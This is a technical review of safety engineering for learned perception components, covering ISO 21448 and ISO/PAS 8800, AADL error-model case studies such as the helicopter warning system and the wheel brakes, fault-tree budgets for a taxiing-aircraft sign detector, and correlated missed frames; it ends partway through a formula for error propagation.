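Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested how much out-of-distribution detection helps with missed people. A standard detector found 64.3% of the people in 2,693 everyday photographs. They then added a gate that rejected suspect images, set to a false-alarm rate of 5%, and measured the share of people found in the images it accepted. That share rose only to between 65.1% and 65.5% when the gate used three existing out-of-distribution methods. Detectors often miss people in familiar kinds of images, for instance when the person is small or partly hidden, and a test for unfamiliarity isn't designed to catch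 those misses.

Their own gate raised the share to 84.5%. They trained it on examples of the detector's misses, and it compares the detector's internal features with those of a general-purpose vision model. The improvement comes from setting aside images in which the detector probably missed someone, not from detecting more people. A car would have to respond to each of those images, perhaps by slowing down.

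The gate did much less well on images unlike its training data. The share was 71.4% in bad-weather images and 19.3% in cartoons. Across six such categories it averaged 34.2%, compared with 32.8% for one existing method. The paper describes the gate's lead in these categories as large, but a difference of 1.4 percentage points does not support that. The gate led the same method by about three points in bad weather, which matters more on a road than cartoons, which matter little there.

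The National Academies' report explains that neural networks have difficulty detecting novelty because they learn only the features their training task requires. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones in a feature the network never learned to represent, the network will not detect that it is new. The report adds that a component that checks whether the car is within its permitted operating conditions may also rely on learned vision, for example to recognise fog. If it does, it will also make errors.

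Published scores for these methods may also leave out the most serious case, in which the detector misses an object entirely. According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), the usual benchmark for object detection measures how well a method flags incorrect boxes. If a camel stands in the road and the detector draws no box around it, the method has nothing to flag and the benchmark does not count the miss.

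The best monitor in the study by Yatbaz and colleagues used summary statistics of the detector's internal activity over four frames. Its AUROC of 0.704 was clearly better than chance, but when it was set to catch 95% of the frames with misses, it also raised an alarm on 76% of the frames without them. On the test data, that means about 870 justified alarms and 3,870 false ones, so a car that braked for each alarm would be undrivable. Hugues and Cancila point out more generally that adding a detector can create new unwanted behaviour, because the system may overreact to a problem that does not exist. In the older terms, a false alarm is a commission by the monitor.

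### When nothing is broken

A detector can miss a pedestrian even when the lens is clean, the processor works and the software has no bugs. For example, it may return an empty list when a pedestrian crosses the road carrying a sheet of plywood that hides most of their body. The detector has still computed exactly the function that its training produced.

*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers this case. Its central term is "functional insufficiency", which can take two forms. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or flaw in the description of what the system should do, such as a cruise-control specification that omits a factor affecting safe following distance. A performance insufficiency is a limit on technical capability, such as a sensor's range.

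An insufficiency has no effect until a triggering condition, a specific circumstance on the road, activates it. The component then produces a wrong output, which ISO calls an output insufficiency, and the vehicle may behave hazardously as a result. In the plywood example, the hidden body is the triggering condition, and the detector's limited ability to recognise partly hidden people is the performance insufficiency. The empty list is the output insufficiency, and the car's failure to brake is the hazardous behaviour. ISO's own example involves a false detection instead of a missed one. An emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a highway.

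ISO acknowledges that one could interpret these insufficiencies as systematic faults, meaning faults built into the design. It treats them separately because ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses departures from it. In the causal vocabulary used here, a gap in the training data is a fault, so the missed pedestrian can have a root cause even though nothing is broken. Sometimes no particular gap explains the miss. The National Academies' report notes that distant objects can be ambiguous in the image itself and that learning methods tend to favour common cases over rare ones. It concludes that learned perception will never be perfect and that system designers must allow for this.

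*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) explains that ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas, by whether they are known or unknown and hazardous or not. The aim is to reduce the risk from both hazardous areas. For a learned detector, the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is harder to reduce, because nobody can list in advance all the images it will misread.

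ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification that extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI, covers the risk from "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements", according to ISO. It also proposes a causal model of an AI system's insufficiencies, which developers use to derive safety requirements and ways to reduce risk. Its chapter on errors sorts root causes into classes and classifies errors by their effect on safety. Neither grouping matches the division of errors by value, timing and presence.

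The same error can therefore fall under different standards, depending on its cause. Suppose the detector's list reaches the tracker 50 ms late. If a hardware fault has slowed the processor, the delay is a malfunction under ISO 26262. If the network is too large for the processor, the delay is closer to a performance insufficiency, for which ISO 21448 gives limited calculation performance as an example. If an attacker has overloaded the processor, the delay falls under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard.

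ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines the use of large language models in vehicles, concentrating on latency and on value alignment, meaning whether a model's behaviour matches human values. It finds the solutions in both standards incomplete for such models and notes that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment.

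### Three premises of the older standards

Standards such as ISO 26262 and ARP4761, which is used in aviation, usually trace a failure to a combination of basic events, each with a probability. Hugues and Cancila argue that this approach rests on three premises that are false or insufficient for increasingly autonomous systems. The first two are that a human operator can act as the last safeguard and that a finite set of requirements fully describes each function. The third is that applying rigorous standards gives confidence in a system's safety, but existing standards do not consider high levels of autonomy.

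How badly the premise about the human operator fails depends on the system. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react at 20 m/s covers 30 m before braking, but someone supervising a slow delivery robot may well have time to stop it. The criticism of the standards is now out of date. Hugues and Cancila presented their paper in July 2022, a month after ISO published ISO 21448, which explicitly covers insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms. ISO/PAS 8800 followed in 2024.

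Their objection about requirements is the strongest. Hawkins shows that engineers can write measurable requirements for a learned component, but a requirement such as "95% of frames within 80 m" specifies only how often the network must be right. Engineers leave the rest to the training data, which can never cover every possible input, as the National Academies' report points out.

Hugues and Cancila also argue that researchers have paid too little attention to the boundary between the AI and the platform, meaning the sensors, processors, networks and batteries that support it. They describe problems in both directions. The platform can disturb the AI when irregular timing violates an assumption the AI depends on, so that a timing error in the platform becomes a value error in the AI's output. For example, a neural network might estimate speed from two successive frames after training only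 on frames 50 ms apart. If a delay stretches the gap to 70 ms, an object approaching at 20 m/s moves 1.4 m between frames instead of 1 m, and the network may estimate its speed as 28 m/s.

The AI can also disturb the platform it runs on. In Hugues and Cancila's example, a robot must carry an object through an unmapped building and recognise the person who should receive it. Its exploration software may use up the battery before the robot arrives, or overload the processor so that other programs miss their deadlines. Similarly, if the car's detector shares a processor with the brake controller and takes longer on a crowded street, braking may be late even though the brake controller contains no learned part.

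*Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that large models may exceed their time limits. An engineer who checks only whether the detector's boxes are correct will miss these effects.

### The case for keeping the older categories

The case for classifying errors by their effects also applies to learned components, because the tracker and planner must handle missing, false, misplaced and late objects whatever produced them. This is a reason not to give learned components a classification of their own, with types such as "hallucination" or "distribution shift". Hawkins's three requirements are good evidence that the distinctions between effects are useful in practice. Even Hugues and Cancila, who want a new approach to safety, label a diagram of the boundary "Timing? Value? Accuracy/confidence?". Timing and value are old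 categories, and an inaccurate confidence score is a value error in the score.

The newer standards also depend on an analysis of the whole vehicle. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have carried out safety analyses and written system-level requirements before work on the AI begins. Using the same terms for faults in a radar, a neural network and a brake controller makes it easier to connect the vehicle-level analysis to the work on the AI.

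The classification has two difficulties with learned components. First, it relies on human labels for the correct values. The National Academies' report lists missing and badly placed bounding boxes among the defects of training data, and the same defects in test data would make a correct output count as an error. Second, the term "omission" does not indicate how often an error occurs, and a detector that meets Hawkins's requirement can still miss a sign in one frame in twenty during normal operation.

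The types also leave out the conditions under which errors occur, so labelling two similarly trained detectors "omission" does not show that both may miss the same pedestrian carrying plywood. The sensible remedy is to keep the types and record more information, including the triggering conditions and, if it has been measured, the error rate.

### Robots driven by vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and produces a robot's movements. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, classifies problems in such systems mainly by where they arise. The first layer contains sensors and actuators, and the second contains the operating system, communication buses and other supporting software. The third contains perception, planning and the vision-language-action model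 itself, and the fourth contains cloud services and training data. A camera frame delayed on a bus is therefore a second-layer problem, and a failure to detect a person is a third-layer one. Ranjbar and colleagues' review also divides autonomous systems into layers, in this case hardware, system software and applications.

Feng and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of safety. Functional safety concerns hardware failures and software faults, physical safety includes limits on the force a robot may apply to a human body, and behavioural safety concerns the robot's actions. They emphasise that problems rarely stay in the layer where they begin, and that an attacker's laser or a chance reflection may cause the same perception failure. Classifying faults by layer helps to locate a cause and trace its path but does not describe the error that reaches the next component, so the layers complement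 the older types.

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put a hot pan on the table, and the model does not detect a child's hand there. The instruction is harmless, so a filter that checks only the text will accept it. Feng and colleagues recommend also checking each proposed action against physical constraints. This check would catch an out-of-range value, such as a movement faster than the arm can safely make. But a smooth, slow movement towards the hand could still pass if the check relies on the same mistaken perception.

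If the model goes directly from images to movements, it produces no list of objects, so the missed hand never appears as an omission at any connection. The first error an engineer can annotate is a wrong movement command. To represent the omission separately, the model would need to output an intermediate list of detected objects, or the robot would need a second detector.

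## Case studies of architecture error models

Engineers have published AADL models with error annotations for a helicopter warning system, an aircraft engine controller, an aircraft's wheel brakes and a pump that delivers painkillers. None of the four systems includes a learned component, so the models are only indirect evidence about using this modelling method with AI.

### The helicopter shadow project

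In 2014 the US Army was developing a system to warn helicopter pilots of threats, obstacles and terrain. A fusion component in the system combines observations from the aircraft's sensors into tracks, which record where each object is. Honeywell and a joint Sikorsky–Boeing team each had a contract to build a version of this component, as part of a demonstration of the Army's Joint Common Architecture. Meanwhile, analysts from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) and the company Adventium Labs built AADL models of the system from its documents, to see whether the models would expose problems that the developers would run into later. Boydston, Feiler and colleagues (2023) call this a shadow effort in *Joint Common Architecture (JCA) Demonstration Architecture Centric Virtual Integration Process (ACVIP) Shadow*, a paper first presented in 2015.

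The analysts reported about 85 findings, 70 from analysing the requirements and 15 from analysing the timing. Some were contradictions. *Potential System Integration Issues in the Joint Multi-Role (JMR) Joint Common Architecture* (Feiler and Hudak, 2015) reports that one document put the distance for making a pilot aware of an object at 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) and another at 25 km. The documents also required the system to check for stale data without defining the age at which data became stale. One contractor expected the system to send sensor data to its fusion component, while the specification called for the component to request it.

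Response time was a more serious problem. The system had 1,600 ms from the appearance of a threat to deliver the fused track. Feiler and Hudak assumed that the fusion component would run once a second. An observation that just misses one run can wait 900 ms for the next, and that run may take 1,000 ms. Converting and storing the data can take another 300 ms, so the worst-case total is 2,200 ms. According to Boydston and colleagues, the system could barely meet the requirement even in the best case.

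Procter and Feiler call another finding one of the most interesting. Data on the aircraft's own location travelled along two paths, and the computation on one took much longer. The analysts classified this as an asymmetric timing error. Procter and Feiler do not give the delays, but if one path took a second longer and the helicopter were flying at 70 m/s, a component that used both paths would have two positions 70 m apart. Each would have been correct when the aircraft measured it, so a range check would accept both.

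A safety analyst and an expert on the system found this error through discussion, using the model and the Error Library as prompts. They discussed the library's error types while looking at a model of the system's functions, and adapted the types to the system. For example, they turned the general "service omission" into the failure of a particular subsystem. They then repeated the exercise for the hardware. The finding is good evidence that the library helps experts ask useful questions, but weaker evidence for the automated part of the method.

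Feiler's *Architecture-led Requirements and Safety Analysis of an Aircraft Survivability Situational Awareness System* describes the safety analysis that followed. The hazards considered were loss of the whole service, false warnings, missing warnings about real threats, and late warnings. A neural obstacle detector can endanger a car in the same four ways. The analysts traced each hazard back to its possible sources and derived requirements for the system's health monitor that the original documents lacked, chiefly that it should detect these conditions and inform the pilot.

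Some of the sources involved no broken part. Boydston and colleagues describe a sensor that delivers new data while the fusion component is requesting data. The component may then receive a corrupted mixture, which can cause a false warning or hide a real threat. In its solicitation, the Army had assigned the fusion component assurance level E, the lowest of aviation's five levels, meant for software whose failure would not affect safety. The analysts used the stricter level C for the warning system as a whole. This seems better, because Feiler and Hudak note that collisions with wires destroy more aircraft than enemy fire does.

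The integration team confirmed several of the 85 findings. It dismissed others because it had already changed the requirements without the analysts' knowledge. Several more had not yet been checked in integration tests when Boydston and colleagues wrote their paper. They also report that the contractors found some of the same problems independently.

That independence is doubtful. Boydston and colleagues stress that nobody should warn the developers in advance, but Feiler and Hudak record that the SEI presented a summary of the issues to both contractors in July 2014. One contractor raised the problem of delays the following month.

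It is also unclear how much AADL helped find the defects. The analysts found many of them while building the models, before they ran any analysis tool. Boydston and colleagues compare this work to a well-structured document review. A team that read the same documents just as carefully without AADL might have found many of the same contradictions, but the project had no such team for comparison.

### An engine controller and an infusion pump

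The engine controller example comes from the SEI's 2016 report on its safety process. Feiler and colleagues present the example as an illustration and state that it does not represent an operational controller and is not a comprehensive safety assessment. The controller receives thrust commands from the pilot and the autopilot, regulates fuel flow and gets the engine's fan speed as feedback.

The report identifies the engine's hazards twice, once with aviation's standard hazard assessment and once with STPA. The two lists are almost identical: no thrust, too little thrust, too much thrust, slow changes in thrust, no shutdown on command and complete loss of control over thrust. Most of these hazards fit the Error Library easily. No thrust is an omission, too much or too little is a value error, and a slow change is a timing error. The same engineers drew up both lists for the same example,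 which makes the agreement less impressive.

Each hazard leads to a safety requirement. For slow thrust, the engine must provide the commanded thrust in "xxx seconds". The analysis shows that the design needs a time limit, but someone who knows how the aircraft flies has to supply the number.

The example also shows why it helps to model alternatives early. In the design that Feiler and colleagues chose, the pilot's and autopilot's commands reach the controller separately. In another design they mention, the pilot's command passes through the autopilot, so an autopilot that stopped sending messages could also cut off the pilot. An error model would show this before anyone built either version. Feiler and colleagues caution that the aircraft safety industry had yet to evaluate the process as a whole extensively.

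The medical example is the Open PCA Pump, an open-source design for patient-controlled analgesia. The patient presses a button to receive an extra dose, called a bolus. Sireum's *Awas Documentation*, which accompanies a tool for tracing flows through AADL models, identifies frequent bolus use as a severe overdose threat and notes that real pumps have killed patients by delivering too much of the drug. In the Error Library's terms, an extra dose that the pump should have refused is a commission, and a dose of the wrong size is a value error.

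The pump's model separates functions from physical parts and keeps the safety subsystem, which detects and mitigates faulty behaviour, apart from the rest. Its error annotations cover both functions and physical parts, and errors can pass between them in either direction. For example, a fault in a physical part can corrupt a software function, whose wrong output can then make a working motor deliver too much. The documentation describes a realistic design with open files, which makes it useful for teaching and for testing tools, but it does not evaluate whether the error model made a pump safer.

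### The wheel brake system

Two groups have modelled an aircraft wheel brake system that aviation guidance documents use as a worked example. *AADL Fault Modeling and Analysis Within an ARP4761 Safety Assessment* (Delange, Feiler and colleagues at the SEI, 2014) presents two EMV2 models of the system, a simple one and a more advanced one that separates the braking functions from the equipment that performs them. From the simple model, the SEI group generated a hazard assessment, a table of failure effects and a fault tree, which is a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the basic events, such as part failures, that can cause it. Engineers usually prepare these documents separately, so generating them from one model should make it easier to keep them consistent when the design changes.

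The other group, from the University of Minnesota and Collins Aerospace, worked under a NASA contract. *Architectural Modeling and Analysis for Safety Engineering* (Stewart, Liu and colleagues, 2021) models brakes for eight wheels, with a main hydraulic circuit, a backup circuit and an emergency pressure reserve. The model has 169 component instances of 30 types, arranged in five levels, and 141 fault instances of 33 types. Typical faults are a valve that sticks open or closed and a sensor that outputs the opposite of the correct value.

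The study used the AADL Safety Annex, an extension developed by the same researchers. Each component has a contract of assumptions and guarantees. The pedal sensor, for example, guarantees that its electrical signal matches the pedal's mechanical position. A fault replaces the correct output with a wrong one. A model checker, a program that tries to prove that a property holds in every possible state of a model, then determines whether the brakes can still meet their safety requirements. If they cannot, it produces a counterexample that identifies the active faults.

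With only one fault allowed, the checker found that an inverted pedal signal could lock all the wheels when the pilot had not touched the pedal. The requirement allows unintended braking less than once in a billion take-offs, but the model gives this fault alone a probability of 5 in a million, which is 5,000 times the limit. The brake computer's redundant channel takes over only when the active channel has a detectable fault, and "pedal pressed" is a plausible signal. Stewart and colleagues suggest a monitor that compares the signal with the mechanical pedal, or three sensors that vote.

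The annex can also list the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of faults that cause a given hazard. The table shows how many sets of one to five faults Stewart and colleagues found.

| Hazard | 1 fault | 2 faults | 3 faults | 4 faults | 5 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of all braking | 7 | 0 | 0 | 256 | 57,600 |
| Loss of braking on the left | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of braking on the right | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
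| Unintended braking, all wheels locked | 182 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unintended braking of all wheels | 8 | 3,665 | 28,694 | 883,981 | Out of memory |
| Unintended braking of one wheel | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For unintended braking of all wheels, the program ran out of memory after finding more than 1.5 million combinations of faults, too many for anyone to read. Keeping only the combinations more probable than one in a billion left the 8 single faults and 3,665 pairs, which is still a lot of work for an analyst.

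Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. A model with 141 faults cannot have 182 single-fault cut sets. Stewart and colleagues also count 113 subsystem guarantees in one place and 246 in another, so they may have taken the numbers from different versions of the model. The pedal finding does not depend on these totals, because anyone can trace the inverted signal from the sensor to the wheels.

The probabilities rest on the assumption that faults occur independently. Stewart and colleagues give a counterexample in which the main and backup hydraulic pumps share a compartment, so one explosion can destroy both. Engineers can declare such a shared cause in the annex, but the cut-set analysis did not yet take it into account. The analysis would treat the loss of both pumps as two separate faults and greatly underestimate its probability.

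### Declared and derived propagation

In EMV2, the engineer declares which errors each component creates, passes on or stops. Stewart and colleagues compare this with their own approach, the Safety Annex, on a simplified version of the brakes. Suppose the pedal sensor stops working. In EMV2, the engineer declares that the sensor can send "no service", that the brake computer turns this into "no value", and that the valve passes "no value" on to the wheels. A tool then joins these declarations into a path from the sensor to the wheels. In the Safety Annex, the engineer specifies only that the sensor's output is stuck at zero. The contracts already describe how the computer and valve respond to zero, so the checker finds by itself that the pilot can press the pedal without getting any brake pressure.

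Engineers can use EMV2 before they know how the components will work, which is its great advantage. Delange and colleagues show that a few lines per component are enough to trace errors through a control system, and they recommend doing this at the start of work on systems with hundreds of interacting parts. The SEI's modelling tool, OSATE, can also report error types that a component receives but does not handle, which helps engineers find some of the error paths they overlooked.

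Delange and colleagues' introductory example shows the danger of relying on declarations. One set of sensors feeds two controllers. A fault manager receives both controllers' commands, checks whether either controller is faulty and passes a command to the actuator. The model declares the fault manager an error sink, a component that stops the errors it receives, for every type of error. In the analysis, an error in one controller therefore never reaches the actuator. But if the sensors give both controllers the same wrong reading, the two commands will agree and the fault manager may not reject them. The analysis misses this path because of the declaration. Delange and colleagues use the example to introduce the notation and explain that engineers can later distinguish between error types, which would let them correct the model if they notice the problem.

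Derived propagation is strongest in this situation. If the fault manager's contract describes how it compares the two commands, the checker can derive that two identical wrong commands will pass. Stewart and colleagues argue that handwritten propagation rules become complex and lead to mistakes, which the fault manager example makes plausible.

The drawback is the work of writing contracts. The wheel brake model needed 36 assumptions and 246 guarantees, by the higher of the two counts. Engineers can also use these contracts to verify the design without faults, which Stewart and colleagues advise doing first. If a contract is wrong, the paths derived from it will be wrong too. The annex derives propagation only where errors travel as data. Engineers must still declare by hand that a failed processor affects the programs running on it, or that an explosion affects neighbouring pumps, so they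 can forget a path in the annex as well.

The evidence on scalability is mixed. The annex can check a model one level at a time, so it can handle larger systems than it could by checking the whole model at once. It still ran out of memory on a textbook brake system when the analysts asked for combinations of five faults. EMV2's labels carry no values, so following them should take less computation, but the resulting paths also contain less information. A fair test would have separate teams model the same system in each notation and count the hours spent and the paths missed. Stewart and colleagues' comparison instead relies on code fragments for the simplified brakes.

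### Byzantine faults

The Safety Annex models a Byzantine fault by inserting an extra element on each connection from the faulty component, so that each receiver can get either the correct value or its own wrong value. The engineer's architecture model stays the same.

Stewart and colleagues tested this on four computers that send one another their identification numbers. Without faults, every computer ends up with the correct numbers. A single Byzantine fault is enough to break this guarantee, because the faulty computer can give each of the others a different number.

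The analysts then added an agreement protocol with a second round of messages, in which each computer reports what it received in the first. The checker proved that the three non-faulty computers always agree, whichever computer is faulty. When the analysts allowed two faulty computers, the guarantee failed. Theory predicts both results, since tolerating two Byzantine faults requires seven computers and a third round of messages. The experiment is therefore a good test of the tool, though it revealed nothing new about the protocol.

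In EMV2, an engineer can label the numbers with an asymmetric value error to record that the copies may differ. The label does not contain the numbers, so the analysis cannot determine whether the second round restores agreement. The engineer would have to declare that the protocol stops the error, which is what the analysis is supposed to establish. The Safety Annex is the better method for Byzantine faults.

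### Evidence from the methods' developers

Most of these studies come from people who created the methods. Feiler was the lead architect of the AADL standard, and his co-author Steve Vestal developed the language from which AADL grew. Stewart and colleagues evaluated their own annex. This is a reason for caution about claims that the methods save money or work better than others. It is no reason to doubt findings that readers can check, such as that two documents gave different warning distances or that an inverted pedal signal locks the wheels.

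Boydston and colleagues conclude that on a real programme, engineers would have corrected the problems before the Army invited bids, which could have saved time or money. They planned to compare when the shadow team and the developers had found each defect, and to estimate the costs and benefits of finding it earlier, but had not yet done so. They also cite a forecast, which the shadow project did not test, that this kind of modelling could save $2.4 billion of the $9.2 billion cost of a new aviation system with 27 million lines of code.

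The studies are also poor evidence that any list of errors was complete. The 85 findings say little about how many problems the analysts missed, and only later tests or years of operation could show that. The wheel brake analysis was a thorough search of the faults in its model, but engineers had chosen those faults and may have missed some.

CMU SEI (2023) describes the process from the shadow project as a way to detect defects early in systems where timing, safety and cybersecurity are critical. However, few case studies have been published since 2024, and detailed error models for systems with learned components appear to be rare, both in AADL and in SysML v2, the latest version of a widely used general language for modelling systems.

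In EMV2, an engineer could label the car's neural detector as a source of omissions without describing how it works. But the Safety Annex requires a guarantee that holds whenever the component has no fault, and nobody can guarantee that a neural network will report every pedestrian. An engineer could still write that guarantee as an ideal and treat each missed pedestrian as a fault. The checker could then determine how many consecutive misses the tracker and planner can tolerate before the car fails to brake in time.

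## Putting a learned component into a fault tree

A fault tree traces an unwanted event back to basic events, each of which needs a probability. Engineers usually state this probability per hour of operation or per demand, meaning each time the part has to work. A neural network's error rate is instead the share of test images it gets wrong.

If the car's detector misses the vehicle ahead in 10% of frames, then at 20 frames per second it produces 7,200 misses in an hour of following traffic. Nearly all of them are harmless because the tracker bridges the gaps. The right figure for the fault tree depends on how many frames the system needs in one demand and how the misses are distributed among them, so neither 7,200 failures per hour nor a 10% failure probability per demand would be a sensible entry.

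*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* explains that engineers in civil aviation give probability targets only to hardware. Software gets an assurance level, which sets how rigorous its development must be, and nobody estimates how often it will fail. Conventional software therefore offers no precedent for giving a learned component a failure probability. But a neural network developed rigorously can still miss one sign in ten, so it needs a failure probability as well as an assurance level.

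### An error budget for a sign detector

Ganesh Pai, a KBR contractor at NASA's Ames Research Center, wrote that 2025 paper to derive such a number. Its emergency braking system is for an aircraft taxiing at an airport. The system uses a camera and a neural network to detect "No Entry" signs, and warns the crew when they approach a prohibited area. It can also brake automatically, but Pai analyses only the warning. Because the pilots also watch for signs, a malfunction of the warning counts as minor, and aviation guidance allows a minor failure once in 1,000 flight hours.

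An earlier analysis of the same system allowed a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for missed signs. It halved this figure because an aircraft passes two signs per flight on average. The learned component's probability of failing to confirm a sign must therefore be at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

The next step is to define the demand. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 m/s), the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft at 6 m/s², so it travels about 66 m before stopping. The detector has to work from 85 m away, which leaves roughly 19 m, or 1.2 seconds, to find the sign. The design uses 12 images for this and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of them, in any order, so the pilot gets no warning if the network misses the sign in seven or more.

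If p is the probability of a miss in one image and the misses are independent, the probability of no confirmation is

Pr(no confirmation) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. (The paper misprints the last exponent in two places, but its results match this form.) The sum reaches the budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin, which brings the sum down to about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

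A test set can only estimate p, so the last step is to work out how large the set must be. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average may lie from the true average. The number of images must be at least ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), where ε is the tolerated difference and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. With ε at 0.012, half the gap between 10% and 12.4%, and δ at 0.001, the test set must contain 26,393 independent images. Pai notes that the bound is pessimistic and that other methods could need fewer.

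Treating a network's misses as a basic event departs from normal practice, since a trained network has nothing random in it. The same image always produces the same output. Pai's answer is that the images themselves arrive at random. The failure probability is the combined frequency of all the images that the network gets wrong:

Pr(failure) = Σ 1(x) Pr(x)

Here 1(x) equals 1 if the output for image x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and Pr(x) is how often x occurs. This definition is sound, but the failure probability depends on where the network is used as well as on the network itself. At a foggier airport, Pr(x) changes and so does the failure probability, even though the software is the same.

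The analysis also assumes that nothing in view resembles a "No Entry" sign and that the images arrive uncorrupted and in the right order. It leaves out false alarms, which Pai admits makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be. For example, if five detections were enough to confirm a sign, the network could miss up to about 18% of images and still meet the budget. But five false detections would then trigger a warning, and the calculation doesn't account for that risk.

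### When one miss makes the next more likely

The formula's most doubtful assumption is that errors in successive frames are independent. Successive frames show almost the same scene, and a deterministic network tends to treat almost identical images alike. If glare makes it miss a sign in one frame, the glare will probably still be there a tenth of a second later, and the network is likely to miss the sign again.

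Suppose a detector misses an object in 10% of frames and five misses in a row cause a failure. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses the object in five given frames is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If each miss makes the next one 90% likely, the probability is 0.1 × 0.9⁴, about 0.066, or 1 in 15. Assuming independence in the second case would underestimate the probability by a factor of about 6,600, even though the error rate on the test set is 10% in both cases.

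The table extends the comparison to two larger windows. In the last column, a miss follows a successful detection about 1.1% of the time, which keeps the overall miss rate at 10%.

| Event | Independent misses | Each miss makes the next 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Five given frames are all misses | 0.00001 | 0.066 |
| Five misses in a row somewhere in 35 frames | 0.0003 | 0.25 |
| At least seven misses in 12 frames, the aircraft's rule | 0.00005 | 0.08 |

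The car can travel for 35 frames before it must brake for the stalled van. For the aircraft, a network that exactly meets the 10% requirement would leave about 8% of signs unconfirmed, roughly 400 times the budget. The 90% figure is only an illustration. Pai gives no measured correlation, and the real value will differ between detectors and kinds of scene.

Pai concedes that the frames are correlated and offers two replies. One is that random behaviour lies between perfect detection and constant failure, so requirements derived from it are the tolerable worst case. This does not hold for the requirement on single images, because a network that either detects a sign in all 12 frames or misses it in all 12 can miss 10% of single images and therefore fail at one sign in ten.

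The other reply is much better. The formula only sets the requirements, and engineers must then test the component on real, correlated sequences against every requirement, including the original budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Such a test needs no assumption about frames, but to show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 2 × 10⁻⁴, the component would have to pass about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure. Engineers also cannot count each approach as 12 independent images towards the 26,393.

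### Limits on patterns of missed frames

Engineers can also write the requirement in terms of error sequences from the start, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) did for automated driving in *STEAM & MoSAFE*. STEAM is a set of concepts for describing which sequences of errors are dangerous, and MoSAFE is a method for finding them. Both refine ISO 21448, which Czarnecki and Kuwajima think lacks a way to express that missing one frame is harmless but missing thirty in a row is not.

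Czarnecki and Kuwajima's main example is a car at 15 m/s that approaches a stationary vehicle. It brakes gently at 1 m/s² and should stop 5 m short after 15 seconds. Whenever the car's software loses the vehicle ahead, it stops braking and may even speed up, so it has to brake harder later. The brakes can slow the car by at most 8 m/s². Czarnecki and Kuwajima calculate that interruptions in braking totalling less than 1.97 seconds cannot cause a collision. Above 3.57 seconds, the impact speed may exceed 10.3 m/s (37 km/h), which puts the collision in the most severe injury class.

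They then work backwards through the software. The planner stops braking exactly when the tracker reports no vehicle, so a dangerous pattern at the brakes appears unchanged in the tracker's output. Tracing that pattern back to the detector is harder because the tracker bridges some gaps and not others. They use the fact that the tracker can remove misses but never adds any, which avoids having to list every dangerous sequence. With one frame every 0.1 seconds, a collision therefore requires the detector to miss at least 19 frames out of 150, however the misses are arranged.

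"At least 19 misses in 150 frames" then becomes a single event in the fault tree. Engineers estimate its probability by counting how often it happens in recorded approaches. This estimate already reflects any correlation between misses, which makes it better than a miss rate per image.

The limit is strict for scattered misses. A detector that independently misses each frame with 10% probability would miss at least 19 of 150 frames in about one approach in six by chance alone, even though a tracker that bridges a few frames would make nearly all of these misses harmless. A team with such a detector would have to describe the tracker more exactly or accept a requirement much tighter than it needs.

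Czarnecki and Kuwajima adjusted a version of the model to a real self-driving software system and checked it in a detailed simulator. The model predicted that up to 16 consecutive missed frames would be safe, including nine that the tracker bridges. The simulated car had no collisions in 100 runs with 23 missed frames, but collided in 17% of runs with 24 and in every run with 27. The prediction was conservative mainly because the model assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as it could whenever it lost the obstacle.

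They then suggest limiting the probability of 24 or more misses within 56 frames. This is less cautious than using the calculated limit, and 100 runs without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of up to 3% at 23 frames. The test also covered only one scenario, with a stationary obstacle.

A more general disagreement is whether engineers need to identify the causes of misses. ISO 21448 calls for engineers to identify triggering conditions, such as a sheet of plywood that hides a pedestrian. Czarnecki and Kuwajima reply that this may be impossible for a neural network, because the cause can be a background detail that nobody can describe. They consider it enough to divide driving into categories of road, weather and vehicle, and to measure the rate of dangerous patterns in each. This works for conditions that the test data contain in realistic proportions. But engineers who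 do not know what triggers the misses cannot tell whether the data contain enough of it, so searching for triggers is still worthwhile even if it finds only some of them.

The method also needs a list of detected objects on which to set a limit, so it does not suit a single network that turns images into steering and braking.

### Learning from data how errors spread

MoSAFE derives the path of an error from a description of the software. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, instead estimate from recorded errors how strongly one module affects the next. In their model, the expected number of errors per second in module m at time t is

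λₘ(t) = λₘ⁰ + Σᵤ Σⱼ αₘᵤ exp(−βₘᵤ (t − tⱼ))

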